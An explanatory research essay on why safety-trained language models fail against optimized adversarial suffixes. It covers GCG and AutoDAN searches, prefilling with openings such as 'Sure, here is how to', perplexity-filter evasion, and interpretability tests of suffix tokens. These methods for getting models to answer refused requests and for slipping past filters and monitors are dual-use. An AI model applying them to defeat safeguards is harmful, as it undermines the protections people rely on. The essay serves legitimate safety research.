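# What optimized adversarial prompts reveal about how language models' safety training fails

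## How models learn to refuse, how attack prompts are found, and what would count as an explanation

An adversarial suffix is a short string of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A search program finds these strings by swapping pieces of text in and out and keeping the swaps that move the model towards a compliant answer. The result usually reads as nonsense, with word fragments, stray punctuation and broken bits of instruction. The strings became widely known in 2023 through *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues), which described a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

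By then, developers had put considerable effort into safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Since the release of ChatGPT, people had been writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Automated jailbreaks are also interesting because the search uses no theory of refusal and finds prompts that stop it just by improving a score. Those prompts may contain information about how safety training works inside a model and why it fails, or they may be accidents that teach very little. Telling which requires knowing roughly what a model computes between a request and the first word of its answer.

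### From a request to the first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to a running total for every token. The layer's attention block adds information from other tokens, and its feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that token alone. The running total at a given token after a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation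 for the token after that.

Only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and at each token a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. Because heads cannot use later tokens, a suffix placed after the request cannot change any activation on the request's own tokens. It can affect the model's output only through its own tokens and those that follow.

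Chat software places each message inside a template that adds tokens the user never typed. The template usually contains a system prompt with general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, and a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These last tokens sit between the suffix and the answer, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the final one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this general design as standard, with a caveat about generalizing from open models to commercial ones: Google has documented the design for Gemini and OpenAI for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the evidence for Claude is indirect, and OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

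A language model first learns to continue text from huge collections of web pages, including objectionable ones. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Usually, annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chat model learns to refuse harmful requests because refusals are the preferred answers to them. This training makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely after a harmful request, but the model is still able to write the harmful answer. Some researchers call safety training shallow because so much of its effect is on the first few tokens of the response.

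### Writing the opening for the model

The simplest way to exploit this is prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, defines prefilling as fixed text that starts where the assistant's answer starts, after the request and the template tokens. If the opening is an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is how to", refusal tokens become unlikely. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) attributes this to the model conditioning on a context that implies compliance.

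Ordinary chat windows don't allow prefilling, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and some companies have offered it as a convenience. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for enforcing output formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's software changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). On open models, prefilling remains a strong baseline. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prefilling alone had an average success rate of 49.6% across five open models before the paper's proposed repair was applied.

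GCG optimizes a suffix to make the model produce the same opening that prefilling supplies directly. A suffix that only makes the model begin with "Sure" should therefore work about as well as prefilling, and any effect beyond that needs a different explanation.

### The search

GCG starts from a harmful request followed by an arbitrary string, and from a target: an opening for the answer that agrees to the request and restates it. The score, or loss, is the negative log-probability of that opening:

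$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the model's full input, including the template and suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the target opening, which is $H$ tokens long. The opening's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. The loss is about 6.9 if that probability is 0.001, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1.

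To lower the loss, the program has to change the suffix, but it can't adjust a token slightly, only replace it with another vocabulary entry. The rest of the model is smooth, so the program can compute a gradient, which estimates how much the loss would fall for each possible replacement token at each position in the suffix. These estimates are rough, so the program uses them only to list promising swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample from the list to measure the true loss, keeps the best swap, and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues present GCG as a small change to AutoPrompt, an older method that considered one position at a time instead of all of them.

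The target restates the request because a search aimed only at a first word such as "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke. The loss contains no term for harm or refusal, or for what the model writes after the opening. If a suffix also disturbs whatever produces refusals inside the model, that is a by-product of the search.

The same procedure can search for one suffix that lowers the total loss over many requests or several models. Zou and colleagues tested this on AdvBench, a benchmark they built that includes 500 harmful instructions. They optimized a separate suffix for each of two open chat models, using 25 requests, and then tried each suffix on 100 new requests to the same model. Vicuna-7B, which had learnt from ChatGPT's answers, answered 98 of them, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 84. AutoPrompt also reached 98 on Vicuna, which suggests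 that Vicuna was easy to attack, but only 35 on Llama-2.

The larger surprise came from commercial models whose internals the search had never touched. Zou and colleagues tried 388 requests on five of them:

| Model | Request alone | Best of two suffixes optimized on Vicuna | At least one of several suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
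| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The widely reported figures came from the last column, although elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. That column measures how often an attacker succeeds by trying several strings, and the middle column is closer to what a single string does. The ranking of the models is also hard to interpret. Vicuna is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and in computer vision, attacks are known to transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues offered this as a reason for the high GPT numbers but did not run the test they proposed, which was to build similar copies of the other models. They also suggested that a separate filter on incoming text may explain part of Claude's resistance.

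### What a success rate measures

All these figures are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered, so they depend on what counts as an answer. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, using human judgment where needed. Simpler judges look only at how an answer begins. This works especially badly for GCG, which optimizes the prompt to produce a particular beginning, because an answer can open with "Sure" and then decline. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges substantially overestimate GCG's success compared with GPT-4o judging answers by their meaning.

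Even with a good judge, two success rates may not be comparable. Zou and colleagues collected one deterministic answer per request from GPT-3.5 and the Claude models, but sampled eight from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. That difference alone would raise the success rate reported for PaLM-2. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on such comparisons.

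Two narrower measures, universality and transfer, are based on the success rate. Universality is the range of harmful requests on which one suffix works within the same model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) scores it as the suffix's success rate over a fixed set of 741 requests, with a trained classifier as the judge. Transfer is success on a request or model that the suffix was not optimized for. So the 84% on new requests to Llama-2 shows both universality and transfer across requests, while the commercial results show transfer across models. A high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other, and an explanation of why a suffix works on many requests in one small model may not explain its success on GPT-4.

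### Two accounts of why safety training fails

The most influential explanation of jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), appeared in the same month as GCG and deals mostly with prompts that people can read. It proposes that safety training fails in two ways.

Under the competing objectives explanation, training gives the model several goals that usually agree: continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these goals conflict. One example from Wei and colleagues asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. After that phrase, a refusal would be an odd continuation in ordinary text. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this prompt, against 3% with no attack. When Wei and colleagues changed the cheerful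 phrase to "Hello!", the figure dropped to 6%. So the wording mattered, though the gap is only seven answers against two, and Claude v1.3 refused every request under both versions. Their other pair of prompts supports the explanation better. Rules that forbade the usual phrases of refusal got answers to 25% of the requests from GPT-4 and 16% from Claude, while the opposite rules got none from either model.

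The second account, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can have abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, an encoding that represents text as strings of letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, as expected under this account, since a model cannot misuse an ability it lacks. But when only the request was encoded and the answer was in plain text, compliance fell to 9% for GPT-4 and to zero for Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses. They point out that the cheerful phrase exploits the same property, so their clearest example of mismatched generalization relies partly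 on the mechanism of the first account.

They acknowledged a larger limitation, which was that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly on closed models. Later papers still treat these explanations as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test the second one.

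An unreadable suffix fits both mismatched generalization and competing objectives. It looks like nothing in safety training, which points to mismatched generalization. The search that produces it also pushes the model towards an opening after which refusal is unlikely, which is competing objectives almost by design. Success rates are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the model complies in either case. They seem to differ in what happens inside the model before it complies. If generalization fails, the processes that normally lead to a refusal should never start, whereas if objectives compete, those processes should start but be overridden.

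### Reading the prompt and measuring the model

The text of the suffix gives some evidence about how it works. Zou and colleagues withheld their full strings but discussed fragments, one of which contains a nearly grammatical instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in front, even though the search began from an arbitrary string and followed noisy gradients. This fragment is weaker evidence about the model than it looks, because it paraphrases the target that the researchers had written into the loss. It does show that the model responds to plain requests for an agreeable opening, but manual jailbreaks had already shown that. Another typical fragment reads as garbled advice about grammar and a colon. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the readable fragment may be just one of many strings that would have worked.

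The other source is the model itself while it processes the string. Here the suffix's meaning in English does not matter. A researcher compares activations with and without the suffix, then intervenes in the computation to see which differences matter. Researchers used this approach of comparing and intervening to find the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it stops refusals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) mentions later work that finds several such directions. Ferrando and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that trace a prediction to parts of the input from methods that trace it to components of the model. The two can lead to different conclusions, since a gibberish string may still act through a component that researchers can identify and repair, while a fluent prompt may contain a plausible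 story about the model's weakness even though the attack works through something else. Measuring activations requires the model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems.

### Four tests for an explanation

When a component of a model behaves oddly under attack, four tests help decide whether that behavior explains the attack: cause, specificity, generality and use. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, shows how the first two work.

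If a component causes an attack to succeed, blocking it should stop the attack and restoring it should bring the attack back. To block a component, researchers often use attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from drawing information from another. To restore it, they use activation patching, which copies activations from a run in which the attack succeeded into one in which it failed. Blocking alone is weak evidence, since a damaged model may stop complying because it has stopped doing most things. In the prefilling study, cutting the attention from the early part of the answer to the prefilled words raised refusals by 21 percentage points. A separate intervention restored a signal of harm to the early part of the answer and partly brought back refusals. Because both effects were partial, this route seems to account for some of the attack's effect and leave the rest unexplained.

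An explanation is specific if other prompts, or other interventions of the same size, do not show the same effect. If a harmless suffix about the weather changes the component as much as a GCG suffix does, the change is common to suffixes in general. The prefilling study includes two such controls. Cutting an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have the effect, so the link to the prefilled words is real. But a base model, which has had no safety training, depended on those words in the same way. The study concludes that prefilling works because models ordinarily continue a text in the way it began, and that it does not actively suppress any safety mechanism. Without the base model, a reader could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence of a flaw in safety training.

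An effect may pass both tests and still hold only for one string in one model. To be general, it must appear across suffixes, models and kinds of attack. Most published measurements come from small open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, did their main analysis on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma2 and checked the critical results on two other models. Size may matter a good deal. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, but they compared three models from three different developers, so size was not the only difference.

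The last test of an explanation is whether it predicts failures that nobody has yet observed or supports a repair. A prediction made in advance is more convincing, because a repair can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it. For example, a filter that rejects unreadable text would stop most GCG suffixes, and building one requires no theory of what happens inside the model. The prefilling study argues for a repair that does depend on its findings. The model represents a harmful request as harmful just as strongly when prefilling makes it comply as when it refuses, so a monitor that reads this representation from the prompt should be immune to the attack. This argument is sound for prefilling, because the prefilled words come after the prompt and cannot alter any activation on it. An adversarial suffix, however, is part of the prompt. A monitor that read only the request's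 own tokens would still be immune, provided it could tell where the request ends, but one that read the template tokens just before the answer would rely on activations that the suffix can change.

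## What the tokens of an unreadable suffix carry

Readable fragments, such as the one about "Sure" that Zou and colleagues found, can make a suffix look like a garbled message that could reveal the weakness the attack exploits. This interpretation relies on two claims. The weaker claim is that some tokens have a meaning that a person can recognize and that influences the answer. The stronger claim is that those tokens describe the flaw in safety training, so that someone who studied enough suffixes could work out what went wrong.

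Researchers have mostly tested the modest claim, by deleting, replacing and reordering tokens and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. Several of these experiments use prompts unrelated to harmful requests. These prompts serve as a control, because a pattern that also appears with them is not specific to safety training.

### Unreadable prompts for ordinary text

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from ordinary prompts and searched for unintelligible strings that made a model behave similarly. They found that these strings, which they called evil twins, transfer between models. For example, several models are more likely to explain how stars form after the string "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after a plain question about what creates new stars.

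In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed the parts of such prompts. They recorded how a model continued fragments of Wikipedia text, then used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main analysis covers 208 of these prompts for Pythia-6.9B, a base model with no safety training, and they repeated the main experiments on five other models.

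The first step was to delete tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed identical. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed roughly 20% of all tokens, probably because the search fixes the number of tokens in advance and some are only filler. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained.

The last token could almost never be removed. It usually leads naturally into the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the unreadable prompts never occur in that data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in normal text.

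They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens keywords. Other tokens, which they call fillers, could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens without changing the continuation, but deleting a filler did change it. Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona.

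People can also pick out the important tokens to some extent. The four authors labelled each token as important or not, and the median number of working substitutes was 2 for the tokens they thought important and 15 for the rest. But they could see the continuation while labelling, so they were explaining a prompt afterwards, which is much easier than predicting what an unfamiliar string will do.

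All of this supports the modest claim. As a control, Rakotonirina and colleagues then repeated these experiments on the original Wikipedia fragments. On average they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token again mattered most, and the rest again divided into keywords and fillers. So the structure seems to come from how language models process text in general, and we would learn little about safety training from finding keywords in a jailbreak suffix.

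Some of the details may not carry over to chat models. In a chat model, the template tokens separate the suffix from the answer, so the last token of a suffix lacks the privileged position it has in Pythia. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also found that optimized tokens can work when they come before the request. Prompts were also less redundant in the one instruction-tuned model that Rakotonirina and colleagues tried. Only 27% of them could lose any token, and the average loss was 0.4 tokens out of ten.

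### How easily the prompts break

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran similar searches on four chat models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. They collected 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. For each sentence, they searched for a message made entirely of gibberish that made the model reproduce the sentence exactly.

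On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens in a successful prompt came from the target sentence, although having more of them did not make success significantly more likely. Other tokens were related to the sentence's source. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never appear in the sentences themselves. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the search exploits associations the model learnt in pretraining.

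The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Moving at least four tokens to other positions broke over 95%. Rakotonirina and colleagues likewise found that shuffling the tokens destroyed almost all resemblance to the original continuation, even when they left the last token in place. Because order matters, a list of keywords doesn't fully explain what a prompt does.

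This fragility is consistent with the finding that most unreadable prompts contain spare tokens, because Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for a token that could be removed, while Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random. If about a fifth of the tokens are dispensable, a random deletion should break about four prompts in five. Both experiments also required the model to reproduce a text exactly. A jailbreak only has to get the request answered, so a jailbreak suffix might still work after edits that would count as failures in these experiments.

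Their finding that deleting all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts does not by itself show that punctuation has a special role. Punctuation is common in these prompts, so the edit usually removes several tokens at once, and removing any two already breaks more than 90%. A fair test would compare deleting the punctuation with deleting the same number of other tokens.

All four models reproduced the harmful strings more often than sentences from any other source. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the rates were 55% for harmful strings and 40% for Wikipedia. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not extend to prompts unlike those it covered, which is the mismatched generalization account. But the harmful strings might also be easier because they are predictable. Models are easier to steer towards predictable text, and by the paper's measure the harmful strings and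 the Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable of the four sets.

A comparison with plain instructions also suggests that gibberish's effect isn't specific to harmful text. Cherepanova and Zou asked the models directly to repeat each sentence. By their figures, Llama-2-7B gave a typical token of a harmful string a probability of about 8% after the plain instruction and 62% after gibberish. For Wikipedia sentences, the probabilities were 15% and 55%.

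### Deleting tokens from jailbreak suffixes

In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreak suffixes contain redundant tokens. Their method learns a weight for each token during the search, drops the tokens with low weights, and restores any whose removal raises the loss. They applied it to GCG and two later variants, using three open chat models and 50 requests from AdvBench.

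On average, only 1.5% to 7.5% of the tokens could be deleted, depending on the variant and the length of the suffix. In the most redundant example shown, a suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18. Punctuation and function words such as "the" tended to get lower weights than words with more content, which agrees with what Rakotonirina and colleagues found in prompts for ordinary text.

The low averages probably understate the redundancy, because a token is restored if the loss rises without it, even if the model would still have answered the request. The evidence that deletion does no harm is also rough. GCG's average success rate was between 77% and 81% both with and without deletion, but the change on individual models ranged from a fall of eight points to a rise of ten, or four and five requests out of 50. Mu and colleagues judged success by searching responses for refusal keywords, which tends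 to overestimate GCG's success.

A more basic problem is that deletion only shows which tokens a suffix needs. In the prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, many tokens couldn't be deleted but could be replaced by any of hundreds of unrelated tokens. If jailbreak suffixes are similar, many of the tokens that survived deletion in the Mask-GCG experiments are fillers with no meaning to interpret. Telling fillers from keywords would require replacement tests, scored by a judge that reads the whole answer.

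### One suffix on many requests

A researcher can add a whole suffix to many different requests and look for what the answers have in common, instead of interpreting the suffix's tokens. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unleashing the Unseen*, which first circulated as *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* Their thesis is in the earlier title, and by a feature they mean a consistent property of the answers, such as a format or a style.

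The researchers began with only harmless data. They had Llama-2 answer 1,000 ordinary requests as poems, then did the same with answers in structured points. For each set, they optimized a single suffix to make the model answer in that format whatever the request. Some of these suffixes consisted of tokens, and others were embedding suffixes, which are sequences of vectors that correspond to no actual tokens. Nobody can type an embedding suffix into a chat window, but it is easier to find because the search can adjust the vectors smoothly.

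On Llama-2, both token suffixes produced the intended format on about 87% of new harmless requests. With the suffix for structured points, the model also answered 67.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but with the poem suffix it answered none. The gap was wider with the embedding versions, where it answered 99.4% and 3.8% respectively. Mistral-7B answered most harmful requests with either suffix, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as weakly aligned, so the Llama-2 results are more informative.

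The poem suffix shows that imposing a strong format on the model is not enough to stop refusals, and that something specific to structured points does stop them. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly because many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. It may also matter that a refusal fits easily into a poem but awkwardly into a numbered list, though this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

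They then reversed the procedure, optimizing suffixes on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, adding them to harmless requests and looking for common properties in the answers. One token suffix produced bullet points in the answers to 78.6% of harmless requests and got 77.8% of harmful requests answered. Embedding suffixes produced other patterns, including answers that kept repeating phrases or drifted into basic programming.

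This evidence is weaker, partly because of how Zhao and colleagues selected the examples. They acknowledge that some suffixes produced no pattern they could recognize, either because there was none or because they missed it. Most of the named examples are embedding suffixes, and all come from their own optimizer rather than GCG. One example suggests that the style may be incidental, since an embedding suffix associated with storytelling produced that style on only about a quarter of harmless requests but got the model to answer 93.5% of harmful ones.

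One study argues that the suffix controls the answer, and supports this by comparing last-layer activations for the request alone, the suffix alone, and the two together. With the jailbreak suffixes, the activation for the combined prompt correlated strongly with the suffix's and weakly with the request's. With the poem embedding suffix, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the request's, and the model refused. These results fit the study's claim, but they are only correlations. With the jailbreak suffixes, the model still answered the particular harmful request it received, so information about the request must have survived in some form that this measure largely misses.

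### Training on harmless answers

If certain formats can displace refusal, a model fine-tuned on them should lose some of its safety even without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on sets of 1,000 harmless examples, using GPT-4 to filter out harmful material. Two sets contained the poems and the structured points. Two more contained answers to harmless requests with jailbreak suffixes added. A control set contained random harmless requests with ordinary answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning.

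| Harmless training data | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary answers | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poems | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Structured points | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repetitive answers, from a jailbreak suffix | 89.0% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| Programming-style answers, from a jailbreak suffix | 52.3% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

Zhao and colleagues obtained the GPT results using only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. The control set rules out the simplest explanation, that any harmless fine-tuning removes refusals to this extent. The poems again had little effect. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work by Luxi He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that were especially damaging to safety and found that many were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

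By the tests set out earlier, this is the strongest part of the case, because Zhao and colleagues predicted a failure from the first two experiments and then observed it in models they had not used to find the suffixes. But the result doesn't show that the suffix and the fine-tuning act in the same way inside the model. Safety training has much of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer, and fine-tuning on answers that always open in one way may simply replace those tokens. The repetitive and programming-style answers were also by-products of a search for harmful compliance, so they may differ from ordinary answers in more than the style that Zhao and colleagues named.

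### The comparison with adversarial images

Zhao and colleagues took the idea from a well-known argument about image classifiers. An adversarial image has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier is responding to real patterns in the data, which people don't see and which small changes can reverse. Before that, researchers had often treated such errors as quirks of the classifier.

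They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. For a problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

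A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on unmodified ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the new classifiers got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would learn to answer incorrectly. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have contained information that helps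 identify real images of the new classes.

The two arguments have the same outline but differ in what each step means:

| Step | Ilyas and colleagues: images | Zhao and colleagues: suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| What a feature is | A property of the input that helps predict the correct label | A property of the output, such as a format |
| Such features occur without any attack | Ordinary image collections contain predictive patterns that small changes can reverse | Ordinary harmless answers have formats that one suffix can bring out on many requests |
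| Attacks make use of them | Small changes to an image reverse those patterns | Some jailbreak suffixes also produce a consistent format |
| Why the model fails | It relies on patterns that really do predict labels | The format dominates the answer and displaces refusal |
| Main test | Train only on altered images and test on normal ones | Train on harmless answers in the format and test for refusals |

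The first row matters most. Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns that people cannot perceive, while Zhao and colleagues count a feature only if they can recognize it in the answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave open whether other suffixes exploit non-robust features. So even if both papers are right, Zhao's experiments do not confirm the older theory in a new setting. The tests also differ. Ilyas and colleagues show that a model can learn the original task from the altered images alone. Zhao and colleagues remove the suffix, train the model on an answer format, and then measure what it has lost.

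Later uses of the older argument can obscure its limits. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that exploit aberrations of one classifier and reflect no pattern in the data, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that traces of robust features accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with fixed wrong labels is less open to this objection, since its robust features push towards the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a model can generalize after training on unaltered images that are all mislabelled. He treats the original result as one case of learning from another model's errors. Together the replies leave a weaker thesis, that some adversarial examples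 use real patterns. The corresponding thesis for suffixes would be that some use real patterns and others exploit aberrations of one model, and a researcher would have to find out which kind each one is.

### Whether the tokens describe the flaw

The evidence is fairly good that some tokens in unreadable prompts have recognizable meanings, and that replacing them changes the output in ways that make sense. It gives little support to the more ambitious claim that these tokens reveal flaws in safety training. The meaningful tokens in these experiments mostly relate to the text the search was trying to produce. We would expect meaningful tokens in a GCG suffix to echo the target opening too, as the fragment about "Sure" does, whether or not safety training had a flaw.

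The experiments that reveal most about the flaw examine the model's answers instead of interpreting tokens. Zhao and colleagues found the bullet-point format by reading answers to harmless requests, and they learnt about refusal by comparing that format with poems. Their method could be useful for suffixes that look like pure noise, if researchers run it on every suffix they find and report how often no pattern appears.

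*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) extends the features claim with a design closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues, since it trains models on the unreadable inputs themselves. It replaced the instructions in LIMA, a small set of high-quality training examples, with unreadable equivalents. Three models fine-tuned on the altered set did about as well as the same models fine-tuned on the original, winning between 47% and 52% of direct comparisons. But the answers stayed the same, and models may learn to follow instructions mostly from the answers. And the prompts were harmless, so the result doesn't directly bear on refusal. The paper also reports that models filter out irrelevant tokens and combine the relevant ones, in line with the deletion studies.

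*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares suffixes by the activations they produce inside the model. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses those activations as a long list of components, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper measured how much the most active components overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suffixes overlapped with each other by 0.36 on average and with random text by 0.09, which suggests that searches find strings that look different but produce similar internal states. But random text is a weak baseline. Unreadable prompts optimized to elicit harmless sentences would be a better one, since Cherepanova and Zou found that those also cluster together and apart from random strings. If jailbreak suffixes overlapped with these prompts as much as with each other, the shared components would reflect optimized gibberish in general, not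 anything specific to refusal.

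## Attack prompts optimized to be readable

Examining an unreadable suffix token by token shows little about safety training, but researchers can change the search to produce readable text. If the result reads like a cover story or a set of instructions, its wording might show directly what gets past that training.

Most researchers who built such searches had a more practical aim, which was to get past perplexity filters. These filters reject text to which a language model assigns low probability. The perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

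$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely options. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a median perplexity of 126 for prompts written by ordinary users and an average of 287,884 for GCG suffixes on Vicuna-7B.

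### Rewarding compliance and fluency together

The obvious approach is to add a perplexity penalty to GCG's score, but this does not work well. GCG edits a string of fixed length, and changing an early word in a sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it. Zhu and colleagues' method, AutoDAN, instead writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does. It gives each candidate for the next token $x$ the score

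$$w \cdot \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request}, \text{suffix so far}, x) \;+\; \log p(x \mid \text{request}, \text{suffix so far})$$

The first term is the GCG objective. The second measures how natural $x$ is as the next token, and the weight $w$ sets how much naturalness the search trades for compliance.

The balance between the readability term and the compliance term changes from one position to the next. After "once upon a", only one word is natural, so the readability term dominates and the search picks that word. After "in the style of", hundreds of words fit about equally well, so the compliance term can decide among them. A readable attack prompt therefore mixes tokens that the search chose because they raise compliance with tokens that complete a phrase, and a reader can't tell which are which.

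Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on 25 others, with a filter set to flag 10% of ordinary users' prompts. These are the averages over five runs on Vicuna-7B:

| Method | Perplexity of suffix | New requests answered | Answered with the filter in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
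| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

AutoDAN's suffixes had lower perplexity than the typical user's prompt. That comparison may make them seem more readable than they are, because Zhu and colleagues scored each suffix as a continuation of its request, and a continuation is usually easier to predict than the opening of a message.

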